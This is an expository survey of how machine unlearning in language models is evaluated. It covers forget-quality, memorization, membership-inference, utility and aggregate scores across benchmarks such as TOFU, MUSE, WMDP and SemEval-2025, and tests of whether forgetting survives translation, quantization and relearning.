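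A high p-value doesn't prove that two models are alike. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, and so have truth ratios like those of a retrained model. For example, Block and colleagues report that RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on forget text, had a mean forget quality of 0.53 over five runs on the 200-question forget set. But its ROUGE score on the authors it should have remembered was 0.04, so the model was useless. A refusal-training method had practically the same forget quality and a ROUGE score of 0.53 on those authors.

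### Exact memorization and extraction strength

Dorna and colleagues give formulas for two more scores, which measure how closely a model can reproduce the original answer when the tester supplies part of it.

Exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the question and all the true tokens before each one:

EM = (number of positions where the most probable next token is the true one) / |y|

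where |y| is the length of the true answer. The 61% that Kim and colleagues found for a retrained model on unseen authors is a score of this kind.

Extraction strength measures how much of the answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest without a mistake. If k is the smallest number of tokens that is enough, then:

ES = 1 − k / |y|

A model's extraction strength is 0.8 if it can complete a ten-token answer from the first two tokens, and 0.1 if it needs the first nine.

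Exact memorization and extraction strength can differ widely. Suppose a model predicts nine of an answer's ten tokens correctly but gets the ninth wrong, perhaps because that token names a birthplace. Exact memorization is 0.9, but extraction strength is only 0.1 because the tester has to supply the first nine tokens. If the one mistake is at the first token instead, both scores are 0.9. Predictable wording therefore inflates extraction strength less easily than exact memorization, at least when the fact comes late in the sentence. Extraction strength is also brittle, since a model that reproduces a whole answer except for the last token scores zero. Both scores depend on the original wording, so a model that has lost the wording but kept the fact may score low on both and appear to have forgotten it.

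### Membership inference and privacy leakage

For a deletion request, the goal may be that no one can tell the model trained on a certain text. Membership inference tests this with the forget texts and some held-out texts that the model was not trained on. The tester scores each text by how likely it is that the model trained on it, then computes the AUC for separating the two groups, which is ideally 0.5.

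The LOSS attack measures a model's familiarity with a text by the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which tends to be low for texts the model trained on. The zlib attack divides this loss by the size of the compressed text, so that repetitive texts don't seem memorised just because they are easy to predict. Min-K% averages only the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will usually contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability.

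The held-out texts have to resemble the forget texts in everything except their use in training. If the forget texts are older news articles and the held-out texts are newer ones, a model could assign higher probability to the older ones without having trained on them. Dorna and colleagues created held-out authors for TOFU with the same GPT-4 version and prompts that had produced the originals. Real texts can rarely be matched this closely, so even a retrained model may have an AUC noticeably different from 0.5.

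MUSE's privacy leakage score, PrivLeak, corrects for this by using the AUC of the retrained model as the reference:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.55, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.66 has a PrivLeak of +20%, meaning the forget texts still look too familiar to it. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.33 has a PrivLeak of −40%, meaning the texts look less familiar than they would to a model that had never seen them. The best score is zero. Swapping the positive and negative groups reverses the sign and changes the denominator, so readers should check which group an implementation treats as positive.

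### Multiple-choice accuracy

The score for WMDP is accuracy on its four-option questions. Evaluators usually take the option with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Blind guessing gives 25% on average, but about 95% of blind guessers would score between 22.6% and 27.4% on the 1,273 biosecurity questions, and between 20.8% and 29.2% on the 408 chemistry questions. Small differences between methods within these ranges mean little.

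The score measures only the final choice. A model that always picks option A will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread over the four letters, regardless of what biology knowledge it contains.

Accuracy far below 25% is a warning sign that forgetting is incomplete, because a model needs some trace of the right answers to avoid them consistently. If a model scores 5%, a user can discard its choice and guess among the other three options, which gives an accuracy of about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing without the model. If the user can also see the probabilities of the options, the correct one may stand out as the least probable.

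### When a model forgets too much

When the aim is to delete the influence of particular data, the best method is the one whose ROUGE or extraction strength is closest to the retrained model's, not the one with the lowest score. A model that scores well below the retrained model has forgotten too much.

Deng and colleagues tested an idealised output filter that replaces every answer containing information from the forget set with "I'm not sure". On the 40-question set with Llama-2-7B, the filter had a perfect ROUGE score of 0, compared with 0.41 for the retrained model, but its forget quality was 0.0002. Their own method, which also controls the output, scored 0.39 on ROUGE and 0.16 on forget quality. Dorna and colleagues found a similar pattern using two composite scores, one for memorisation (higher means less memorised) and one for privacy. The retrained model scored 0.31 for memorisation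 and 1.00 for privacy, while gradient difference scored 0.97 and 0.003. Gradient difference had removed far more than the deletion required, and a membership test could easily detect this.

Over-forgetting matters for privacy because it can reveal what the developer removed. Someone could ask a model about a hundred obscure people and get ordinary guesses about 99 of them and gibberish about one, who has probably asked for deletion. The deleted fact may also be exposed. If the model gives reasonable probabilities to someone's father being a teacher, a baker or a driver but almost none to "florist", then "florist" may be the fact that was deleted. Similarly, in membership inference, an AUC of 0.2 separates the groups as well as 0.8 does once the attacker reverses the rule.

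Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, trained image generators without any pictures in the style of Van Gogh and then prompted them for that style. The models produced images in another recognisable style, consistently across training runs. Models that had unlearned Van Gogh's style produced images with hardly any style, so an observer could work out which artist the developer had removed.

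Whether this objection matters depends on the developer's aim. A developer who removes knowledge of how to make a toxin has no reason to hide the removal and may well announce it. No individual's privacy is at stake, and, as with the chemistry textbook, a retrained model is a poor target. The less the model knows about making the toxin, the better, as long as it keeps the related harmless knowledge. A developer who only wants to stop certain outputs also doesn't need to match a retrained model. A plain refusal is a good result in that case, even though a retrained model would have guessed. The warning about multiple-choice scores below 25% still applies to both developers, because it concerns knowledge that remains in the model, not the secrecy of the deletion.

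### How much depends on the reference answer

All the scores above except membership inference use answers chosen in advance. Cho and colleagues tested how much this choice affects forget quality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, used gradient ascent to unlearn the 40-question set, and computed forget quality twice, once with TOFU's paraphrased answers and once with the original answers that the method had trained on.

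They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible result. It rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards when measured with the paraphrased answers, but was −31.05 with the original answers. The unlearned model still recited some of the originals word for word, including the sentence about one author's florist father and game-developer mother. It gave the paraphrases about as low a probability as the retrained model did, but still gave the originals a far higher one. Forget quality also dropped with the original answers when the team unlearned the 400-question set.

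The paper describes these scores as base-10 logarithms, but even if the truth ratios of the two models didn't overlap at all, 40 questions per model couldn't give a p-value below about 10⁻²³. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size. A score of −5.03 is also below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the model did not pass the forget-quality test. The experiment does show that the score can improve a great deal while the model still gives the answers it was supposed to forget.

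Adding more reference answers would help only partly, as a fact can come back in countless wordings. Cho and colleagues instead propose a score called FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, which doesn't use reference answers. For a given question, let p_r be the probability that the retrained model assigns to an answer x, and let p_u be the one that the unlearned model assigns:

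FADE = E[log(p_r(x) / p_u(x))], with x sampled from the retrained model, + E[log(p_u(x) / p_r(x))], with x sampled from the unlearned model

E stands for the average over many samples. Each model writes 100 answers to each question, and the tester calculates the probability that the other model assigns to them. The score is near zero if each model assigns about the same probability to the other's answers as to its own, and it has no upper limit. Even two models retrained with different random seeds don't match perfectly, so Cho and colleagues use the FADE score between such models as the realistic target.

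None of the five methods they tested on TOFU came close to this target. FADE got worse as unlearning went on under gradient ascent and gradient difference. When asked about the profession of an invented author's father, a retrained model gave "a professional videographer" a probability of roughly 0.3, and the answer was also plausible under two more retrained models. All five unlearned models gave it a probability below one in a million. Inverted hinge loss, which three of the same authors had proposed earlier, scored nearly perfectly on forget quality on the 400-question set, but its model answered this question by repeating the word "the".

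The results for images were similar. For the three painting styles tested, FADE was between 84 and 108 before unlearning and between 149 and 342 after, compared with less than 2 between retrained models. Two of the four methods nonetheless fooled a style classifier in at least 98% of cases, and the image benchmark usually measures success by this rate.

FADE matches the definition of unlearning better than forget quality does, but it has weaknesses. Although it does not rely on chosen answers, it still covers only the chosen questions, so it can miss a fact that appears only in response to a different question. Because it has no upper limit, a few answers to which one model gives almost zero probability can dominate the average, which makes it hard to say how much worse a score of 300 is than one of 150. It also penalises polite refusals, because a model that had never seen the data would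 have guessed, so it is unsuitable when refusal is the aim. Cho and colleagues hypothesise that methods designed to lower FADE would also make removed knowledge harder to recover. FADE also needs a retrained model, so it cannot be used for WMDP or RWKU.

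## How retention and utility are scored and combined with forgetting

Unlearning can damage both a model's retention and its utility. Retention is how well the model still handles material close to the forget set, such as the other invented authors in TOFU. Utility is how well it still does everything else, such as solving maths problems or following instructions. A method can leave one almost intact and ruin the other. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the competition that used LUME. After unlearning by one team, Mr. Snuffleupagus, the model scored 0.485 on MMLU, close to its original 0.494, but only 0.167 on questions about the invented people it should have remembered.

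### Model utility in TOFU

Besides the forget set, TOFU has three sets of questions at growing distance from it: the retain set, real authors and world facts. Maini and colleagues compute three scores on each of these three sets, which gives nine in all:

- ROUGE-L recall of the model's answer.
- Probability. On the retain set, this is the length-corrected probability of the correct answer. Questions about real authors and world facts come with several possible answers, and the score is the correct answer's share of their total probability, P(a₁ | q) / Σ P(aᵢ | q).
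- The truth ratio in its rescaled form, max(0, 1 − R).

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 9 / (8/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 0.45, while the arithmetic mean is 0.72. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that strong scores couldn't offset a very weak one. This matters because five of the nine scores, the three truth ratios and the two probability shares, only compare answers with one another, so they could stay high even if the model wrote gibberish. ROUGE would fall in that case and lower the harmonic mean.

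The single number still mixes retention with utility. Suppose all nine scores start at 0.8, and unlearning halves the three retain-set scores to 0.4 without changing the others. Model utility falls to 0.6, the same as if all nine scores had fallen to 0.6. A tester needs the separate scores to tell whether the model lost half its performance on the neighbouring authors or a quarter of its performance on everything.

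Model utility is also well below 1 for most undamaged models, because few models assign very low probability to every wrong answer. It therefore makes more sense to compare a utility score with the target model's own than with 1.

### General ability beyond multiple choice

MMLU is multiple choice, while IFEval requires written responses. So do GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MT-Bench, in which another language model grades the replies in a conversation. Fluency tests check for repetitive or broken text. The helpfulness score that Kale and Harris use also covers coherence, so it reflects some of the same problems.

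Fan and colleagues tested how much question format matters. In their WMDP comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they divided 12 unlearning methods into three families. The first family pushes the model's predictions on forget texts away from the original ones. It includes gradient difference and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to treat forget texts as answers to avoid. The second family, which includes RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations, and the third trains the model to refuse.

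The team measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and two that require written answers (IFEval and GSM8K). They measured forgetting with the usual WMDP accuracy and an additional entailment score. For the entailment score, the model answers each question in its own words, and a second model judges whether the correct answer follows from the response. The score is the share of questions where it does, so it should be low after unlearning.

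The original model had an entailment score of 0.70. The five methods in the first family lowered it to between 0 and 0.03, RMU to 0.16, and the refusal methods to between 0.07 and 0.38. A larger entailment model and GPT-4o-mini gave broadly the same pattern. The first family had the best (lowest) scores, but a model that writes nonsense also scores near zero, and the written utility tests showed that this family had done far more damage than RMU.

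Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the gap was very clear:

| Test on Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP entailment score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | 0.14 | 0.45 |

These methods have nearly equal multiple-choice scores, but the NPO model solved none of the maths problems. It still answered 28% of the hazardous questions correctly, so forgetting was incomplete despite the damage. The table has no scores for the original Qwen model, so we can't tell how much RMU reduced performance.

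Much of this probably happens because multiple-choice scoring ignores every token except the letters A to D. On WMDP questions, the team found that NPO had pushed the model's scores for all four letters down to similar low values, far below those of the meaningless tokens the model actually wrote. A model in this state can still do well on MMLU if the correct letter scores slightly higher than the other three. However, MMLU scores do sometimes reflect the damage. In the paper's test of compressed models, the uncompressed Llama model scored 0.46 on MMLU after NPO and 0.60 after RMU.

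Multiple-choice scores can also fail to show a method's strengths. One of the refusal methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer a refusal to the real answer. DPO had no clear advantage over the first family on MMLU, but its IFEval and GSM8K scores stayed close to the original model's.

### Damage close to the forget set

General tests can miss damage to knowledge near the forget set, where damage is most likely. Maini and colleagues tracked ROUGE while using gradient difference to remove ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B. The score fell sharply on both the forget set and the retain set, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. A model retrained without the ten authors would still know the other invented authors, so the drop on the retain set is damage.

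An average over many subjects can hide large losses in a few of them. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call unlearning benchmarks weak measures of progress and reprint WMDP's own results for RMU. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and on its computer security questions from 65% to 45%.

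Whether this counts as damage is debatable, because some virology questions may depend on the knowledge that WMDP is meant to remove, and a model should get those wrong after successful unlearning. Thaker and colleagues make this point about retain questions in general. They also note that the baseline methods in RWKU failed to do well on the forget set and the neighbour set at once, and suggest that this may be impossible when a benchmark doesn't specify what data to forget. Neither benchmark has a retrained model for comparison, so a tester can't tell how much loss to expect.

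Thaker and colleagues got around this objection by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts WMDP provides for unlearning. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The change shouldn't have made the questions harder, and the original Zephyr-7B model generally did slightly better than before, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy dropped by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category they tested.

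So the RMU model still had the knowledge to answer the ordinary questions, but one word from the forgotten subject was enough to stop it. Thaker and colleagues argue that many unlearning methods in effect learn to classify each prompt as belonging to the forget set or the retain set, and treat the whole prompt accordingly. This is easy on benchmarks that keep the two sets apart, but real users often mix them, for example when a biology student's question about cell membranes mentions a virus.

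The team found similar behaviour on TOFU when they put two questions in one prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. In their example, a retrained model guessed wrongly about the author to forget and answered correctly about the other. A model trained to refuse replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" to the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then corrupts the input, answered both questions correctly, revealing information about the author it was meant to forget.

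They then compared answers to retain questions asked alone and in a pair. The refusal method and ECO both scored well on the single questions but much worse on the paired ones, usually because they refused everything. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both cases. The ordinary test didn't show this advantage, and gradient ascent had looked weaker because it scored lower on single questions. Some of the drop for the other methods may come from the scoring, since the team counted the entire response as the answer to the retain question whenever the model didn't answer in two parts. This seems fair when the model refused the whole prompt. *BLUR* (2025), a later benchmark from several of the same researchers, makes combined questions a standard part of the evaluation.

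ConceptGuard tests an even closer kind of neighbour, the harmless use of the same concept. Kale and Harris used ROUGE to compare each model's answers to harmless questions with the reference answers. Gradient ascent scored 0.09 to 0.13 across four models, even though their version also trained on the harmless texts to preserve them. The released models, which had not been trained on those texts, scored 0.18 to 0.39. Two other methods, RMU and SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO), scored 0.51 to 0.66.

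On harmful questions, gradient ascent had the lowest or joint lowest ROUGE on every model, so a tester who looked only at forgetting would have picked it. ROUGE here compares answers with the texts the models were fine-tuned on, so a high score partly reflects memorised wording. A score below the released model's is less likely to be explained by memorisation, and a language model judge also rated gradient ascent's answers less helpful than the released model's.

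### Four ways to combine the two sides

To rank methods, researchers have to decide how much lost ability they will accept for more forgetting. They have at least four ways to do this, and the choice can change which method ranks first. Suppose the target model has an MMLU accuracy of 0.60. Method A scores 0.70 on forgetting and lowers MMLU to 0.58, while Method B scores 0.95 on forgetting but lowers it to 0.40.

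A tester can set a fixed utility floor, discard any method that falls below it, and rank the rest by forgetting. With a floor at 75% of the target model's accuracy, which is 0.45, B is out and A wins. With a floor at 60%, which is 0.36, both pass and B wins. A floor is easy to understand and stops a ruined model from winning, but it treats a model just above the floor the same as one that lost no utility. Teams can also tune their methods to clear it. SemEval-2025 set its floor for the 7-billion-parameter model at an MMLU accuracy of 0.371, which was 75% of the starting score. Most submissions scored above it, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before they reached it.

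A trade-off curve plots forgetting against utility for a method run at several strengths, so the tester doesn't have to choose a single cut-off. The curves might show that when MMLU is held at 0.58, method A scores 0.70 on forgetting and method B scores 0.50. If MMLU can fall to 0.50, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.85. B would then be the better choice only for a developer who can accept the larger loss of utility. Fan and colleagues drew such curves for RMU, SimNPO and DPO by varying a setting in each. SimNPO removed more knowledge but lost more utility, and RMU had the better trade-off as long as utility stayed reasonably high.

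Maini and colleagues instead plotted forget quality against model utility as training went on. A good method would move straight up, gaining forget quality without losing utility. On the smallest forget set, their four baselines moved almost straight up, but not far enough to pass the 0.05 threshold. On the larger sets, the models that reached high forget quality were unusable. Gradient difference and a refusal method first lost utility and gained forget quality, then partly reversed both changes. A result for a single stopping point can therefore make a method look better or worse by chance. Curves provide the most information, but they take many runs and often cross, so no method is best overall.

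The harmonic mean gives a single ranking and penalises imbalance between the two scores. It is 0.63 for A and 0.56 for B, so A ranks higher. This ranking is meaningful only if the two scores have comparable scales. Forget quality is poorly suited to the harmonic mean because it is a p-value, and values of 0.001 and 0.000001 would both bring the mean close to zero.

SemEval-2025 used a harmonic mean inside an arithmetic one:

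task aggregate = harmonic mean of 12 scores

membership score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

final score = (task aggregate + membership score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

The 12 scores cover recitation and knowledge for each of LUME's three kinds of document, on both the forget and the retain set. According to *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), each forget score is subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better. Zero recall therefore earns the maximum forget score, which can reward over-forgetting.

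If A's and B's forgetting scores stand in for the task aggregate, and both have a membership score of 0.80, the final score is 0.69 for A and 0.72 for B. So B wins under this formula, despite losing a third of the target model's MMLU accuracy:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at 0.45, then forgetting | 0.70 | Excluded | A |
| Floor at 0.36, then forgetting | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |
| Trade-off curve, MMLU kept at 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
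| Trade-off curve, MMLU kept at 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.85 | B |
| Harmonic mean of forgetting and MMLU | 0.63 | 0.56 | A |
| SemEval-2025 formula | 0.69 | 0.72 | B |

Much the same thing happened in the competition. On the larger model, team SHA256 had a final score of 0.711, above the official winner's 0.706, but was disqualified because its MMLU accuracy had dropped below the floor to 0.275, barely better than guessing. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) suggests that the method overfitted because the organisers' private dataset was about twice as large as the public one.

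| Team, 7-billion-parameter model | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Final score | Harmonic mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| AILS-NTUA (winner) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |

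The formula needed the floor because MMLU had little influence on the final score. MMLU accuracy could fall only from 0.494 to about 0.25, the level of guessing, which would lower the final score by just 0.08 after division by three. The membership score can range from 0 to 1, so it can change the final score by up to 0.33. Rescaling MMLU so that guessing counts as 0 and the starting accuracy as 1 would have put AILS-NTUA well ahead, at 0.82 against 0.65. The organisers set no floor for the 1-billion-parameter model, where SHA256 came second. That model was close to guessing on MMLU before any unlearning, so its MMLU result could hardly have lowered SHA256's score.

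A harmonic mean of the three parts would also have put AILS-NTUA ahead of SHA256 without a floor, but it would have moved Mr. Snuffleupagus from fourth place to second. That team had the weakest task aggregate in the table and had lost much of the retain set. It would have risen only because ZJUKLAB and YNU had very low membership scores. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership inference and ROUGE alone can't establish whether unlearning succeeded. ZJUKLAB's low membership score gave it an interest in arguing this, but the ranking's sensitivity to that one test supports the argument.

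The winner, AILS-NTUA, also had a weakness that shows in its 12 separate scores but not in its total. It scored at least 0.95 on every forget test, but only 0.493 for reciting the stories it should have kept and 0.556 for reciting the real biographies. Ramakrishna and colleagues add that its model reportedly produced garbage for certain prompts. In their breakdown, the rows for the next two teams, ZJUKLAB and YNU, appear to be swapped. The 12 scores listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's task aggregate, and those listed for YNU have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's.

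## How benchmarks test whether forgetting lasts

The scores described so far come from asking a model a fixed set of questions at one point in time. A good score may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that these questions no longer elicit it. A model that can't name the genre Carmen Montenegro writes in when asked in English might still name it in Spanish, or name it again after the developer compresses the model to run on a smaller machine. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) argues that such tests measure a model's tendency to use the knowledge, and so miss any knowledge the model still has but doesn't show.

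In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) say a model shows behavioural forgetting if it passes a given test. They propose a stronger standard for privacy, information inaccessibility, which requires that nobody can recover the information through any of a specified set of access paths, or ways of getting at the same information. They want benchmarks to test models on the original questions first, then on versions with the same meaning, such as translations, and finally against deliberate attempts to recover the information.

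Testers mostly use three families of test:

| Test | What it measures | What would count as real removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or indirect questions | Whether forgetting carries over to other ways of asking | The unlearned model does no better than a retrained model on any version |
| Compression of the weights | Whether knowledge returns after a change that adds no information | The compressed unlearned model behaves like a compressed retrained model |
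| Relearning | How much of a head start the model has on the removed material | The unlearned model learns the material no faster than a retrained model |

### Asking in another way

Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply paraphrasing the inputs raised scores on supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

Lizzo and Heck tested whether forgetting survives translation, which changes a question's words but ideally keeps its meaning. They used cTOFU, a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with the Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. Bilingual reviewers accepted between 93% and 99% of a sample in each language, so bad translation probably doesn't explain large differences in the results. Lizzo and Heck unlearned in one language with their own method, UNLEARN, which subtracts from the weights a component fitted to the forget set. They then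 measured forget quality in the other languages and counted a p-value above 0.1 as a pass.

The table gives their p-values for Llama 3. The figures in brackets are the corresponding gaps D between the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, calculated with the earlier approximation for 400 questions. To pass, a model needs a gap below about 0.087.

| Language of the test | Gap before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
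|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | 0.257 (0.07) | 0.00165 (0.13) |
| Spanish | 0.27 | 0.197 (0.08) | 0.00004 (0.16) |
| Italian | 0.31 | 0.249 (0.07) | 0.0000009 (0.19) |
| Hindi | 0.31 | 0.0396 (0.10) | 0.154 (0.08) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.26 | 0.174 (0.08) | 0.0896 (0.09) |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every language except Hindi in its own script, but after unlearning in Hindi it passed only in Hindi. Whether a method seems to have worked can therefore depend on the test language, though the failures differed in size. Unlearning in English cut the gap in Hindi from 0.31 to 0.10, so most of the effect carried over and the model only just failed. Unlearning in Hindi carried over much less to Italian.

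A low forget quality also doesn't show that the facts remain, because the score detects a difference from the retrained model but not its direction. After unlearning in English, model utility fell from 0.41 to 0.28 on the Hindi questions but barely changed on the English ones, so some of the difference in Hindi may come from damage to the model. A direct score, such as the share of facts the model still gets right in Hindi, would help settle this. Lizzo and Heck caution that they analysed a single method on invented facts, which a model may store differently from real personal details in its pre-training data.

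Another way to vary a question is to leave out the name. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person by one fact and asks which of several other facts is about the same person. The model has to work out who the person is, or connect the two facts in some other way. The wrong options describe people of the same sex, era and field, because in earlier versions of the test models used pronouns, dates and terms such as "Best Actress" to rule options out.

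Questions that don't name the person are harder even for models that have not undergone unlearning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 78% of questions about little-known actors when the questions named the actor and 62% when they didn't. A low score after unlearning is therefore hard to interpret without the score from before. For their unlearning test, Maharjan and Liu kept only questions on which the original model had identified the person and answered correctly, so every model started at 100%.

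They then tried to remove knowledge of Elon Musk from two models: Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides accuracy, they measured the latent entity leakage rate (LELR), the share of indirect questions for which the person's name appears in the model's written reasoning. The last two columns of the table measure damage, using accuracy on indirect questions about other people and perplexity on general text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting that text.

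| Model and method | ROUGE, direct questions | Accuracy, indirect questions | LELR | Accuracy, other people | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.27 | 58% | 94% | 77% | 13.1 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 0.28 | 69% | 90% | 74% | 11.6 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.11 | 65% | 92% | 76% | 34.2 |
| Llama, original | 0.29 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
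| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.10 | 39% | 0% | 48% | 57.5 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.10 | 40% | 3% | 52% | 27.2 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.13 | 35% | 36% | 37% | 82.3 |

NPO on Qwen is the clearest case of a model losing direct recall but keeping the knowledge. Its answers to direct questions lost most of their overlap with the reference answers, yet it solved 65% of the indirect questions and wrote Musk's name in 92% of its reasoning. Gradient ascent and gradient difference barely lowered ROUGE on Qwen, although they made the reference answers much less probable. The paper's claim that direct recall collapses while associations survive therefore fits these two methods less well.

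The Qwen models also lost about a quarter of their accuracy on questions about other people. Their accuracy on Musk ended only 5 to 18 percentage points below their accuracy on other people, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage. The damage was far worse on Llama. All three methods suppressed direct answers and cut accuracy on indirect questions to 40% or less, but accuracy on other people also fell to about half or below. Under NPO, Llama did almost as badly on other people as on Musk.

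Maharjan and Liu tested whether naming the person in its reasoning helps Qwen answer. They repeated 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, this time telling it not to mention the person's name while reasoning. Accuracy dropped to 63%, which suggests that naming the person helps, though the restriction may also have hampered the reasoning in other ways. The model still answered most of the questions correctly without writing the name, so a low LELR doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

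The same point comes up in their wider test of NPO on Qwen, which covered famous and obscure people in technology, tennis and acting. LELR was 74% to 92% for the famous people and zero for the obscure ones, but accuracy on the obscure people was still 60% to 90%. Maharjan and Liu infer that the model had linked the facts directly, without going through the name. This inference is less certain than the result for Musk because the benchmark averages only 8 to 11 questions per obscure person, so the percentages may be based on few answers. There is also no retrained model to show how many questions a model could answer correctly by judging which facts plausibly go together.

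### Compressing the weights

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take only 16 values. Quantization adds no information about the forget set, so if knowledge that seemed to be removed comes back afterwards, it was still in the weights. Many people run quantized models to save memory, so they could recover this knowledge without trying to.

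Rounding can undo unlearning if the unlearning changed the weights only slightly. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that the rounded weights before and after unlearning overlapped by more than 99.9%, and gives this as the reason a compressed unlearned model behaves much like the target model.

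*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) measured how quantization affects several unlearning methods. With methods designed to protect utility, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Models trained with plain gradient ascent still seemed to have forgotten everything, but only because the method had made them useless. Methods that protect utility probably do so partly by keeping changes to the weights small, and small changes are easily lost when quantization rounds the weights.

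Compression can also reverse a favourable privacy result. The sign of PrivLeak shows whether the forget texts look too familiar to the model or not familiar enough. *QUAIL* reports that, for gradient difference, 4-bit compression flipped this sign and raised the paper's first forgetting score from a perfect 0 to 24.36. Together these changes suggest that the texts went from looking not familiar enough to looking too familiar.

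Fan and colleagues show that the effect depends on the benchmark. They compressed models unlearned with NPO and RMU on the Harry Potter part of MUSE and on WMDP:

| Test | Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, forget questions (lower is better) | NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| MUSE, retain questions (higher is better) | NPO | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| MUSE, forget questions | RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
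| MUSE, retain questions | RMU | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| WMDP accuracy | RMU | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

NPO's forgetting on MUSE lasted when the model was compressed to 8 bits but largely failed at 4 bits. RMU's forgetting score improved at 4 bits, but its retain score fell by more than half, so the compressed model had become worse at answering questions in general. Compression hardly changed the results on WMDP. Researchers who claim that unlearning survives compression therefore need to state the precision and the benchmark, and to report utility alongside forgetting.

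### Training the model again

If the training material in a relearning test includes the forget set, the unlearned model will recover some of the forgotten facts, because any model can learn facts from a text that states them. The test therefore has to check whether the unlearned model learns them faster than a model retrained without the forget set.

Suppose both models answer 20% of the forget questions correctly. After the same brief training on the forget set, the retrained model reaches 50% and the unlearned model reaches 80%. Training alone can account for 30 points of the unlearned model's gain, so the other 30 are evidence that traces of the forget set remained. If the unlearned model had also reached 50%, there would be no sign of such traces in this test. A score of only 30% would not be better than 50%, because the model might be too damaged to learn normally. Dorna and colleagues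 use the same comparison with a retrained model to evaluate how robust unlearning metrics are.

A tester can also train the model on material that doesn't contain the removed facts. If the knowledge returns, the new data can't have supplied it. Fan and colleagues tried both kinds of training on Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning on WMDP. Training on the forget texts raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 0.36 to 0.69 for NPO and from 0.32 to 0.79 for RMU. Training on three ordinary tasks unrelated to biology raised it to between 0.53 and 0.70 for NPO but to at most 0.36 for RMU. RMU therefore looked slightly less durable than NPO in the first test but far more durable in the second.

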